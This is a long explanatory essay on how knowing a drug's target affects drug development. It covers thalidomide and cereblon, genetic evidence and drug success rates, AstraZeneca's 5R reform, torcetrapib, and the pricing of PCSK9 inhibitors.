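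The guess was mostly wrong. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) describes how thalidomide and its relatives bind to cereblon and make it bind proteins that it normally wouldn't, which the cell then destroys. Researchers had known the target for several years without knowing whether the drug switched it off or redirected it, much as with levetiracetam and SV2A.

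### How lenalidomide kills myeloma cells

Two groups in Boston identified the relevant proteins in myeloma in 2014. William Kaelin's laboratory at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute attached a light-producing enzyme to thousands of human proteins, added lenalidomide to cells containing them, and looked for proteins whose light faded. Benjamin Ebert's group measured protein levels directly in cells with and without the drug. Both groups found IKZF1 and IKZF3, also known as Ikaros and Aiolos, which control the activity of genes in certain white blood cells.

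In the key experiment, Ebert's group tested whether lenalidomide harmed the cancer by destroying these proteins. They changed a single amino acid in IKZF3 so that the drug could no longer trigger the protein's destruction. Myeloma cells with the altered protein kept growing in the presence of the drug.

In *Rate of CRL4CRBN substrate Ikaros and Aiolos degradation underlies differential activity*, other researchers lowered the proteins without using the drug. They used short strands of RNA to cut the level of one protein or the other by 60% to 90% in two lines of myeloma cells, which was enough to stop the cells multiplying and kill them. Three other myeloma drugs, dexamethasone, melphalan and bortezomib, left both proteins intact, so the proteins' disappearance was not just a sign of dying cells. However, lowering either protein also lowered the other, which makes it difficult to say how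 much each one matters.

In 2015, researchers reported that lenalidomide works in the chromosome 5 disorder, Revlimid's original use, by causing cells to destroy a different protein, the enzyme CK1α. The abnormal cells have only one copy of the gene for CK1α, so they start with less of the enzyme and are more vulnerable to its loss than healthy cells. By then, doctors had been prescribing the drug for the disorder for about ten years.

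### SALL4 and the birth defects

Neither discovery explained the missing limbs. Researchers had mostly looked for the affected proteins in blood cancers, and Donovan and colleagues suspected that such cells might not make the proteins an embryo needs. So they treated human embryonic stem cells for five hours with thalidomide, lenalidomide or pomalidomide, a third drug in the family, and measured about 10,000 proteins. All three drugs should lower the level of any protein responsible for the defects. Only SALL4, which helps control the development of the limbs and organs, clearly fell with all three.

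Human genetics made the finding much more persuasive. People born with one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have Duane radial ray syndrome, which causes missing thumbs, shortened arms, and defects of the eyes, ears and heart. These defects are so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors have mistaken some of these patients for thalidomide survivors. Donovan and colleagues also estimated that one dose would deplete SALL4 for more than 24 hours, which is consistent with a single tablet causing harm.

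They then explained why rodents had been misleading. Mice are protected by differences in both cereblon and SALL4. At one position in cereblon, humans and the monkeys that are sensitive to thalidomide have the amino acid valine, while mice and rats have the bulkier isoleucine, which gets in the way. When the researchers put human cereblon into mouse cells, thalidomide triggered the destruction of several other proteins but not of mouse SALL4. The drug caused the destruction of mouse SALL4 only after they had also changed five of its amino acids to match the human version and tested it in human cells.

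The case for SALL4 is strong but incomplete. Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that only genetic studies in rabbits or non-human primates could settle its role. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* notes that the defects do not exactly match those of Duane radial ray syndrome, and that the drug also affects other proteins involved in limb development, including p63 and PLZF. More recently, *Neural crest induction requires SALL4-mediated BAF recruitment to lineage specific enhancers* described evidence that these drugs destroy only one of two forms of SALL4.

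In the original cereblon experiment in 2010, thalidomide deformed zebrafish and chicken embryos, even though both species have the protective isoleucine and Donovan and colleagues could not get the drug to remove zebrafish SALL4. The embryos received about 40 times the concentration likely in a patient's blood, so the drug may have deformed them by destroying something other than SALL4. The experiment led researchers to the right target, but possibly through a different chain of events from the one in children.

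### Drugs built on cereblon

The most valuable part of the discovery was that a small molecule could make a cell destroy a chosen protein. Most drugs block a protein by fitting into a pocket on it. IKZF1 and IKZF3 have no suitable pocket, as *Disease-guided targeted protein degradation and clearance* explains, so chemists would probably have dismissed them as targets.

Celgene used this knowledge to improve on lenalidomide. Its chemists could now measure how tightly a compound bound cereblon and how thoroughly it removed IKZF1 and IKZF3, instead of relying on its effect on TNF-alpha. This work produced iberdomide and mezigdomide, which destroy both proteins more efficiently than lenalidomide does. Bristol Myers Squibb acquired the two drugs when it bought Celgene for about $74 billion in 2019, although Revlimid's sales accounted for much more of the price.

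The FDA granted iberdomide (Zenbexus) accelerated approval in August 2026. *Bristol Myers wins 'milestone' FDA approval of myeloma drug acquired from Celgene* (Gardner, 2026) reports that iberdomide could help sustain a group of myeloma drugs whose sales are falling because of generic competition. UCB had similar hopes for brivaracetam. The FDA can base an accelerated approval on a surrogate endpoint. In the main trial, patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment took daratumumab and dexamethasone with either iberdomide or bortezomib. *Zenbexus Combo Nearly Doubles Deep Responses in Relapsed Myeloma* (Feldman, 2026) reports that 41.1% of the iberdomide group had a complete response with no cancer cells found by a very sensitive bone marrow test, compared with 20.7% of the bortezomib group.

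Longer follow-up supported the decision. In the October results, reported in *Iberdomide Regimen Cuts RRMM Progression Risk by 51%, Trial Finds* (McCormick, 2026), the median time before the disease worsened or the patient died was 42 months with iberdomide and 20 months with bortezomib. Half the patients had been in the trial for less than 23 months, so the 42-month figure depends on a minority and may change. The trial shows that iberdomide is a good drug, but not how much better it is than lenalidomide, which Celgene found without knowing the target, because it did not compare the two.

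Other companies used cereblon to target different proteins. A PROTAC (proteolysis-targeting chimera) is a molecule with two binding ends. AACR's *First-in-class Protein Degrader Approved for ESR1-mutated Breast Cancer* explains that one end binds the protein to be destroyed and the other binds part of the cell's tagging machinery. Academic researchers published the idea in 2001, nine years before anyone linked thalidomide to cereblon, but their early versions were large and made poor medicines. Thalidomide and its relatives provided a small option for the end that binds the tagging machinery, and they were already known to work in a pill.

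Vepdegestrant was the first PROTAC to win FDA approval. Its cereblon-binding half derives from lenalidomide, according to *Precision oncology revolution*, and its other half binds the oestrogen receptor, which drives many breast cancers. Arvinas, a company founded on Yale research into PROTACs, developed it. In 2021 Pfizer paid Arvinas $650 million upfront and bought $350 million of its stock in return for a stake in the drug.

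The results were modest for the price. The FDA (2026) approved vepdegestrant (Veppanu) for patients whose tumours have mutations in the gene for the oestrogen receptor. Of the 624 people in the trial, 270 had such tumours. In this group, vepdegestrant held back the disease for a median of 5 months, compared with 2.1 months for the older drug fulvestrant. Among all 624, the difference was not statistically significant.

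Less than two weeks after the approval, Arvinas (2026) announced that it and Pfizer were licensing the worldwide rights to Rigel Pharmaceuticals for $85 million, plus royalties and up to $320 million more if the drug meets certain goals. Arvinas and Pfizer will split the proceeds evenly, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer, Arvinas win $85M upfront in Rigel licensing pact*. Pfizer's half of the initial payment is a small fraction of what it had put in. Rigel launched the drug in August at $29,400 for 30 days' supply (Pinching, 2026, *Veppanu launch brings new option for advanced breast cancer*).

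Investors and large companies have continued to pay for the approach, often before they know whether a particular drug will help patients. In 2024, for example, Novartis paid Monte Rosa Therapeutics $150 million upfront for a compound that uses cereblon to destroy VAV1, a protein in immune cells. Novartis was paying fairly directly for the mechanism, since there was little clinical evidence. Judging by Veppanu, the price can fall quickly once trial results are available.

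The discovery of SALL4's role has been slower to prove useful. Chemists can now check whether a new compound destroys SALL4, and Donovan and colleagues hoped this would lead to drugs without the risk of birth defects. Yet they found that iberdomide, then called CC-220, could also trigger the loss of SALL4. Veppanu's label also warns of harm to the fetus, but a drug that removes the oestrogen receptor might well carry that warning regardless of its effect on SALL4.

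### Who paid for the research

University and hospital laboratories made the main discoveries, largely with public and charitable money. Handa's group and the two Boston groups that found IKZF1 and IKZF3 were academic, and Donovan and colleagues worked at Dana-Farber and other Harvard institutions. Celgene could have afforded a search for the target well before 2010, but it could sell Revlimid without one, and an outside laboratory published the target first.

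Celgene became a serious funder once it knew where to look. Its scientists helped with the work on CK1α, and a Celgene team independently identified SALL4 in the same year as Donovan and colleagues. By then the company was designing new drugs that acted on cereblon and needed to know which proteins those drugs would destroy.

The patients and insurers who bought Revlimid paid for some of this research through the price of the drug. They had no say in it, and they were already benefiting from lenalidomide without an explanation of how it worked. Celgene, and later Bristol Myers Squibb, gained new molecules to sell as lenalidomide lost patent protection. Competitors such as Arvinas also gained, because the target had been published in a scientific journal. Thalidomide's survivors, who had waited longest, got a probable explanation of their injuries but no treatment for them.

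## Human genetic evidence and the odds that a drug succeeds

Keppra and Revlimid were already on sale when researchers found their targets. Most companies now choose a target before they have a drug, but only about one in ten programmes that enter human trials ends in an approval. The most common reason for failure is that the drug does not help patients enough. A company that knew in advance which proteins influence a disease could avoid some of these failures. Human genetics provides this kind of knowledge, and since 2015 several teams have estimated how much it improves the odds of success. Their estimates are the strongest statistical evidence that developers gain from knowing the causes of disease.

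### Gene variants as natural trials

Most drugs work by making a protein more or less active, and some people inherit a gene variant that has a similar effect. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so among people of similar ancestry, carriers of a variant should resemble non-carriers in diet, income and most other respects, like the two groups in a randomised trial. If carriers of a variant that weakens a protein rarely get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the protein may help to prevent or treat it.

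Factor XI, a protein involved in blood clotting, is a recent example. The 2026 essay *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* describes how people born with too little of it have fewer dangerous clots but no more bleeding, the main risk of existing anti-clotting drugs. Bayer's factor XI inhibitor, asundexian, reduced repeat strokes in a large trial without increasing major bleeding. It had failed in 2023 in people with an irregular heartbeat because it prevented fewer strokes than the established drug apixaban. The genetic evidence had identified a useful target, but it could not show whether the drug would work as well as its competitors in every group of patients.

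Natural trials also differ from real ones in that a variant acts from conception, often weakly, whereas a patient may start taking a drug at full strength at sixty, when the disease is well advanced. Their great advantage over laboratory models is that they take place in humans. According to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*, every drug that enters human trials has already worked in some laboratory model of the disease, yet 51% of phase II trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main goal.

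Human genetic evidence comes mostly from two sources. The first is Mendelian diseases, in which a fault in a single gene causes the illness, so there is little doubt about which gene matters. The second is genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which compare the DNA of large numbers of people with and without a common disease. The variants they find usually have small effects, and around 90% lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins, so it is often unclear which of several nearby genes a variant affects.

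### From twice as likely to 2.6 times

Nelson, Tipney and colleagues (2015) made the first large estimate in *The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications*. They took drug programmes from Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that tracks drugs through development, and reduced them to 19,085 target-disease pairs, so ten drugs aimed at the same protein for the same disease counted once. They also listed 16,459 pairs of one gene and one disease or trait.

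A programme had genetic support if the gene for its target appeared in the second list with the same disease or a similar one. The researchers scored the similarity of two diseases from 0 to 1, based on their positions in a standard tree of medical terms, and counted them as similar if the score was at least 0.7.

In diseases that geneticists had studied reasonably well, 2.0% of the pairs at the preclinical stage had genetic support, compared with 8.2% of the pairs with an approved drug. Nelson and colleagues estimated that supported pairs were twice as likely to get from phase I to approval. But more than nine in ten of these approved pairs had no support in the genetic data of 2013, so companies could evidently get drugs approved without it.

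King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, checked what had happened to programmes in the five years after that. This was a stricter test, because the new outcomes could not have influenced the original method. Programmes with Mendelian evidence were still more likely to move from phase II to phase III. The effect of GWAS evidence was mostly indistinguishable from zero in the new data, and in one comparison it was negative. But when King and colleagues kept only GWAS variants closely linked to a change in a protein, the benefit came close to that of Mendelian evidence. The main difficulty seems to be identifying the right gene from a variant.

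The most cited figure comes from *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024). Nelson was again one of the researchers, and the team had a decade of new genetic findings. They matched 29,476 target–disease pairs, from programmes added to Pharmaprojects since 2000, against 81,939 gene–trait pairs. This time they required a similarity of at least 0.8 between the disease and the trait, and they found genetic support for 2,166 of the target–disease pairs (7.3%).

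Their measure, relative success, is the share of genetically supported pairs that advance divided by the share of unsupported pairs that advance. From phase I to launch, it was 2.6. Genetic support made the least difference in phase I and the most in phases II and III, where companies find out whether the drug works.

The advantage varied widely by disease area. It was more than threefold for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, and more than twofold in 11 of the 17 areas. There was no clear advantage for skin, eye and musculoskeletal diseases. Minikel and colleagues suspect that genetics helps most with drugs that change the course of a disease and least with drugs that relieve symptoms, such as painkillers, which doctors use for many unrelated conditions. They had no direct data on this, but targets with many different uses did have less genetic support.

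Relative success also rose as the researchers required more confidence in the causal gene. For each GWAS finding, they measured that confidence with a score from a machine-learning model that estimates which nearby gene is responsible. With Mendelian evidence, relative success reached 3.7. The size of a variant's effect on disease made no clear difference, which makes sense because a variant may barely change a protein that a drug can shut down almost completely.

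### Estimates since 2024

Later studies have mostly also found an advantage, but its size depends heavily on the data. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the 2.6-fold result using a different disease vocabulary. They then replaced the commercial records with public ones. New genetic data hardly changed the result, but relative success fell to 1.52 when they also pooled several open sources of trial data.

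Some of that fall occurs because a higher baseline success rate limits how large the ratio can be. The pooled records link each drug to many more diseases, and the share of drug-disease pairs counted as successful rises from 14% to 36%. If 36% of unsupported programmes succeeded, 94% of supported ones would have to succeed to produce a 2.6-fold advantage. A single, carefully curated public database gave a 2.92-fold advantage, which suggests that the quality of the records matters more than whether they are public.

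*The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 GWAS and estimated relative success at 2.76. Genes involved in very many diseases made poorer targets, and drugs aimed at them were more likely to have had trials stopped over safety. Relative success was 4.8 for targets that had a protein-changing variant and links to between two and five disease areas. However, the researchers chose these two criteria after studying the same approvals they used to test them, so the criteria will probably do less well on future drugs.

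Studies still disagree about whether the size of a variant's effect matters. In *The impact on clinical success from the 23andMe cohort*, Wang, Karagounis and colleagues used data from about 7.5 million customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe and found a relative success of 2.17. Unlike Minikel and colleagues, they found a larger advantage for rare variants with large effects.

*Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing the causal gene, using 992 target–disease pairs whose outcomes were known. The crudest method picks the gene nearest to the variant. Targets chosen this way had 3.76 times the odds of approval of other targets in the same regions of DNA. Surprisingly, the machine-learning score that Minikel and colleagues had used did no better, with an odds ratio of 3.40.

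The third method uses evidence that the variant changes how active a gene is. It comes closest of the three to explaining how the variant causes disease, but it did not predict approval (0.90). Ji and colleagues point out that such studies tend to miss the tightly controlled genes that matter most in disease, so the method may improve with better data. For now, a developer benefits mostly from knowing which gene is involved, and little from this evidence about how it is involved.

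### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that 8% of programmes without genetic support succeed, so a company needs 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 programmes for each approval. If programmes with genetic support succeed 2.6 times as often, their success rate is 20.8% and the company needs about 4.8. The table repeats the calculation for other published ratios.

| Relative success | Where the ratio comes from | Success rate | Programmes per approval |
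|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no genetic support (assumed) | 8% | 12.5 |
| 1.52 | Kostiuk and colleagues, pooled public data | 12.2% | 8.2 |
| 2.0 | Nelson and colleagues | 16% | 6.3 |
| 2.6 | Minikel and colleagues | 20.8% | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | Tsepilov and colleagues, strictest definition | 38.4% | 2.6 |

Even at the lowest ratio, genetic support would save more than four programmes per approval, many of which would have failed only after expensive trials in patients. The saving across a company is smaller, because no company can work only on supported targets. King and colleagues cite an estimate that raising the share of supported drugs in development from 15% to 50% would cut the direct research cost of each new drug by about 22%, give or take 13 percentage points. The estimate assumes the original twofold advantage.

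Drug developers have paid for human genetic evidence. Amgen bought the Icelandic genetics company deCODE for $415 million in 2012. GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe in 2018 and got access to its data for finding drug targets. 23andMe's customers, by contrast, bought DNA tests to learn about their ancestry and health. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

Genetic evidence has so far had little effect on what companies develop. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the target-disease pairs then in human trials and 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned, a difference that could be due to chance. Even for targets with genetic support in at least one disease, companies had put 17 times as much effort into diseases without support as into those with it. This is partly because of delay, since when genetics did prompt a drug programme, the first trial came an average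 of 13 years after the genetic discovery.

### Selection effects and poor records

None of these studies assigned targets to companies at random, so they can't show what would happen if a company switched to genetically supported targets. Companies may put more money and better chemists into projects they already believe in. Geneticists may also look harder at genes that are well known because of successful drugs.

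Another difficulty is that genetic support sometimes appears too late for the developer to have used it. Minikel and colleagues knew the launch year for 38 of the approved pairs with GWAS support, and for 18 of them the support first appeared in the year of launch or later. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* concludes that nobody yet knows how much a company gains by starting from the genetics. Support discovered after launch still has some value as evidence, because it cannot have persuaded the company to try harder, which rules out one kind of bias. King and colleagues' forward test gives further reassurance about Mendelian evidence, though much less about GWAS.

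The underlying records are also rough. *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* finds that Minikel and colleagues' data list the target of statins as a success three times, under three names that all mean roughly "too much fat in the blood". Melanoma and a tumour of the adrenal gland count as a match, with a similarity score of 0.805, but heart attack and acute coronary syndrome, a category that includes heart attacks, score 0.733 and do not. Random matching errors like these would usually hide part of a real advantage, whereas counting a well-supported success three times exaggerates it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

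The share of approved drugs with genetic support depends even more on definitions. Nelson and colleagues put it at 8.2%, while the review *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* gives about 60% for the decade before 2022. Newer genetic evidence explains part of the gap, and looser definitions of support probably explain much of the rest.

Genetic support is a favourable sign, especially when the causal gene is clear, but the evidence is not strong enough for any particular company to expect a 2.6-fold improvement.

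### Why a genetic link is only part of a mechanism

Genetic support leaves out most of the steps between a gene and a disease, and sometimes even the direction of the effect. Minikel and colleagues' method does not record whether a variant strengthens or weakens the protein. A drug that blocks a protein would therefore count as supported even if the genetics suggested that patients needed more of that protein.

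Relative success can be high even when few genetic findings lead to drugs. In type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence are targets of approved drugs. Two large recent GWAS added 645 genes, of which only 2 are targets of approved drugs. Many of the others may be hard to target with a drug, or targeting them may cause harm elsewhere in the body. *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025) found that a side effect was twice as likely when genetics linked the drug's target to a similar condition.

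Some valuable drugs would fail the test. Before 2010, geneticists knew nothing about cereblon that would have given Celgene a reason to target it in myeloma. Lenalidomide redirects the protein, and inherited mutations that only weakened it would not have shown that this was possible.

So genetic evidence, like phenotypic screening, shows that a change produces a useful result without requiring anyone to explain why. A developer who pays for genetics mainly gets a better prediction of whether a drug will succeed.

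### AstraZeneca's "5R" reform

AstraZeneca's research had been less productive than the industry average, and the company reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 to find out why. Lack of efficacy had ended 57% of the projects that closed in early phase II and 88% of those that closed in late phase II. Among 38 phase II projects, 73% of those with some genetic link between target and disease had succeeded or were still active, compared with 43% of the rest. With so few projects, the difference could have been due to chance.

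In 2011 the company began to judge each project by five "Rs": the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Teams had to show that the target mattered in the human disease, that enough of the drug reached the right part of the body, that the dose left a margin of safety, and that they could identify the patients most likely to benefit. They also had to show that someone would pay for the drug. Managers had previously rewarded teams for the number of compounds they advanced. Now they encouraged teams to look for reasons to stop a project.

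AstraZeneca reported that the success rate from choosing a candidate drug to completing phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. A before-and-after comparison can't show what caused the increase, and better knowledge of targets was only one of many changes the company made at once. The 4% rate was also unusually low, so some recovery was likely anyway. Few drugs could go from selection to the end of phase III in five years, so the 19% must largely combine the results of different drugs at different stages. The figures come from AstraZeneca employees who had helped run the reform.

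BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) added that the results covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug. Other companies had already done much to show that such targets matter. The harder test was whether the approach would help with unfamiliar biology.

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) divided each company's new US approvals between 2006 and 2022 by the number of compounds it had tested in people. AstraZeneca had 17 approvals from 129 compounds, or 13.2%, slightly below the average of 14.3% for 18 large companies. This is compatible with AstraZeneca's own figures, because the comparison starts from a later stage of development and mixes the years before and after the reform. But there is no independent sign yet that AstraZeneca is unusually successful. Amgen had the highest rate, at 22.8%.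 This is weak evidence that deCODE helped, because Amgen had only 13 approvals and also makes a lot of antibodies and other biological drugs, which tend to succeed more often.

### Did knowing the target produce more new drugs?

The best-known count of how approved drugs were discovered is Swinney and Anthony's *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011), which covers FDA approvals from 1999 to 2008. Of the 50 small-molecule drugs that were the first to work in a new way, they traced 28 to phenotypic screening and 17 to target-based discovery. Among drugs that followed an existing mechanism, target-based discovery was well ahead. Keppra and Briviact fit this pattern.

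Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*. They extended the period to 2013 and attributed 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based discovery. Another 33 began without a target hypothesis, but the researchers called only 8 of these phenotypic and put the other 25 in a separate group because chemists had started from compounds whose effects were already known.

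The extra five years account for some of the disagreement, since drugs from the target-based programmes of the 1990s were then reaching the market. Much of the rest comes from how the two papers classified biological drugs, such as antibodies. Eder and colleagues included 33 of them in their target-based total, and without them the margin shrinks to 45 against 33. Swinney and Anthony counted 25 biological drugs separately. Adding those to their target-based group gives 42 against 28 and reverses their best-known result.

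Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, went back about 150 years and credited target-based tests with only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs. Sadri also argued that even these drugs owe part of their benefit to off-target effects, which researchers unknowingly selected for when they tested the compounds in animals and people. For most of those 150 years, however, hardly anyone could choose a target first. A fair comparison would need the number of attempts, or the money spent, on each route. None of the three counts includes this information, whereas the genetic studies do at least include failures.

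Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst who helped coin the term "Eroom's law" for the long decline in the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, raises a more basic problem. He argues that companies often find a drug through a mixture of chemistry, animal tests and lucky observations in patients, and that the account leading from target to medicine is written later. Celgene, for example, chose lenalidomide for its effect on TNF-alpha, but a modern database lists cereblon as its target. The genetic studies rely on databases of this kind, so they may credit a company with a target it did not know it had.

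In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. If they are right, genetics is valuable because it is a better test, and a convincing account of the target adds little unless it also improves the prediction.

### Torcetrapib and the cancer drugs with the wrong targets

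A detailed and widely accepted mechanism can still be wrong. People with high levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles, so a drug that blocks it ought to raise HDL and protect the heart. Pfizer's torcetrapib blocked CETP as intended. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reports the drug's main outcome trial, which had about 15,000 participants and which Pfizer stopped early. HDL rose by 72%, but 93 patients died on torcetrapib plus a statin, compared with 59 on the statin alone.

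Some of the harm was probably an off-target effect, because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone. But later evidence also cast doubt on the belief that raising HDL prevents heart attacks. Two later CETP blockers, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, raised HDL and largely avoided these problems, yet they did not prevent heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) tested the belief in people with an inherited variant that raises HDL. If HDL itself were protective, they should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks than everyone else, but they had just as many. A natural trial like this could have warned Pfizer, but this one came out six years after the company had abandoned the drug.

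Researchers can be wrong about what a cancer drug binds to. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs undergoing clinical trials*, examined ten cancer drugs and the six proteins they supposedly acted on. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to remove each protein from cancer cells. The cells still grew normally, so they did not depend on it. The drugs also killed the altered cells as effectively as before, which means the drugs must have been working through something else.

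The team found the real target of one of these drugs, OTS964, by growing cells resistant to it. These cells had a mutation in a different protein, CDK11, which many cancers turned out to need. The experiments show that the usual explanation of how the drugs killed cancer cells was wrong. But because they used cells in a dish, they can't rule out that some of the original targets matter in a patient, for example through the immune system.

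Much of the earlier evidence for these targets came from RNA interference, an older way of reducing a protein that can also affect other genes by accident. Removing a gene with CRISPR is far cheaper than running a clinical trial, and the developers could have learned from the result that they were choosing patients based on the wrong protein. Yet an academic laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor in New York did the experiments. A company whose drug already kills cancer cells has mixed incentives to test the mechanism, because the result might improve its next decision but could also undermine what it tells investors.

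## PCSK9 inhibitors and aducanumab: what insurers paid for

By the time a payer considers a drug, the developer has finished most of the research and can offer results in patients, an account of why the drug should work, or both. When it offers both, it is hard to tell which one persuaded the payer. Two cases make this easier to study. The PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower cholesterol, went on sale in 2015 with an unusually well-supported mechanism but no proof that they prevented heart attacks. Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, went on sale in 2021 with a disputed mechanism and conflicting results from two large trials.

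### How families with high cholesterol led to PCSK9

LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, travels through the blood in particles that can build up in artery walls. Liver cells remove these particles with receptors on their surface. A receptor binds a particle, carries it into the cell, and returns to the surface, where it can bind another. People with familial hypercholesterolaemia have very high LDL from birth, usually because they inherited a faulty gene for the receptor or for the LDL protein it binds.

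Some French families had the disease without a fault in either gene. *Targeting proprotein convertase subtilisin/kexin type 9 (PCSK9)* describes how researchers studied 23 such families and found two variants of a third gene, PCSK9. They published the discovery in 2003. According to *Decoding Primary Hyperlipoproteinemias*, the PCSK9 protein binds to the LDL receptor and directs it to the part of the cell that breaks down waste, so the receptor doesn't return to the surface. The variants in the French families made the protein more active, so their livers had fewer receptors and left more LDL in the blood.

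If an overactive PCSK9 gene raises LDL, people with a weak version should have low LDL and perhaps less heart disease. Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and their colleagues in Dallas tested this in 2006 with data from a long-running American study. *Sequence Variations in PCSK9, Low LDL, and Protection against Coronary Heart Disease* reports that Black participants with one of two variants that disable the gene had 28% less LDL on average and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. White participants with a milder variant had 15% less LDL and a 47% lower risk.

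The first of these estimates is based on very few people. *Proprotein Convertase Subtilisin/Kexin Type 9* reports that over 15 years, 1 of the 85 Black carriers had a coronary event, compared with 9.7% of Black participants without the variants. The true reduction in risk could have been anywhere from about 19% to 98%. Larger studies of the milder variant later put its effect at about 30%. But the variants clearly lowered risk, and the carriers seemed healthy. The Dallas group also found a healthy woman with almost no working PCSK9. Her LDL was 14 milligrams per decilitre, while most adults have more than 100.

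Decades of work on other drugs also supported the case for PCSK9. Trials of statins had already shown that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks. *Primer on PCSK9 genetics* (2014) quotes the geneticist Sekar Kathiresan as saying that if anything in medicine is certain, it is that LDL causes heart attacks. Pfizer had no such trials to rely on when it bet on raising HDL with torcetrapib.

Several companies set out to block the protein with antibodies. Amgen developed evolocumab, sold as Repatha, while Sanofi and Regeneron developed alirocumab, sold as Praluent. Each antibody sticks to PCSK9 in the blood and keeps it from attaching to LDL receptors, which then survive longer and clear more LDL. Patients inject the drug once or twice a month, and their LDL falls by about 60%. The first human trials began about six years after the French discovery, less than half the average wait for drug programmes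 prompted by genetics.

### Approved by the FDA, refused by insurers

The FDA approved Praluent in July 2015 and Repatha a month later. The companies had shown that the drugs lowered LDL, but both labels stated that the drugs' effect on heart disease and deaths had not yet been determined. The FDA still granted full approval because it accepted LDL as a reliable surrogate endpoint.

Praluent's list price was $14,600 a year and Repatha's was $14,100, while generic statins cost a few dollars a month. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a non-profit that assesses drug prices, estimated that the health benefits would justify roughly $5,400 to $7,700 a year. Millions of Americans on statins still had high LDL, and the institute calculated that the price would have to be about $2,200 a year to keep total spending within what the US health system could readily absorb.

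Insurers responded by making doctors apply for permission before each patient could start. *Association of Prior Authorization and Out-of-pocket Costs With Patient Access to PCSK9 Inhibitor Therapy* (Navar et al., 2017) followed 45,029 patients whose doctors had prescribed one of the drugs in its first year on the market. Insurers eventually approved 47% of these patients. About a third of those approved never collected the drug, so fewer than one in three patients in the study started treatment.

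Patients' own costs had a large effect on whether they picked up an approved prescription. Fewer than 8% of those who had to pay nothing left it at the pharmacy, compared with over three-quarters of those who had to pay more than $350. The drug, its mechanism and the missing evidence about heart attacks were the same for all of them.

### FOURIER and the price cuts

Amgen had started an outcome trial, FOURIER, in 2013, more than two years before Repatha's approval. *Evolocumab and Clinical Outcomes in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* (Sabatine, Giugliano and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial, in which 27,564 patients were randomly assigned to evolocumab or a placebo. All had diseased arteries and an LDL of at least 70 milligrams per decilitre, and were already taking statins. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

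Evolocumab lowered the median LDL from 92 to 30. After a median of 2.2 years, 9.8% of patients on evolocumab had died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or stroke, gone to hospital with unstable chest pain, or had a procedure to reopen an artery. The figure on placebo was 11.3%, and the drug reduced the risk by 15%. For the three most serious events (cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke), the figures were 5.9% and 7.4%, a reduction of 20%. The drug did not reduce deaths when they were counted separately.

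People could predict from the mechanism that the drug would reduce heart disease, but not how much it would do so over two years. People born with the milder PCSK9 variant had 15% less LDL and at least 30% less heart disease. Patients who took the drug in FOURIER had 59% less LDL but only a 15% lower risk. This is probably because carriers have low LDL all their lives, while the patients started treatment in their sixties, on average. Consistent with this, the reduction in the three most serious events grew from 16% in the first year to 25% after that.

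NEJM Journal Watch described the benefits as somewhat smaller than anticipated and expected debates about price. With a difference of 1.5 percentage points, doctors had to treat about 67 patients for 2.2 years to prevent one from having any of the listed events. At Repatha's original list price of $14,100 a year, that treatment would cost about $2.1 million (67 × 2.2 × $14,100). Insurers paid less after rebates, and longer treatment would probably prevent more events, but the cost was still hard to defend.

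In 2017 Amgen agreed to refund Harvard Pilgrim, an insurer in New England, the cost of Repatha for any patient who had a heart attack or stroke while taking it. Few insurers could rely on such outcome-based refunds alone, because only a minority of patients have a heart attack or stroke, and the insurer still pays in full for everyone else.

In 2018 Sanofi and Regeneron reported their own outcome trial, in which Praluent also cut the risk of serious events by 15%, and offered insurers lower prices in return for easier access. In October 2018 Amgen cut Repatha's list price by about 60%, to $5,850 a year, and its rivals matched that a few months later. At that price, the cost of preventing one event in the calculation above falls to about $860,000.

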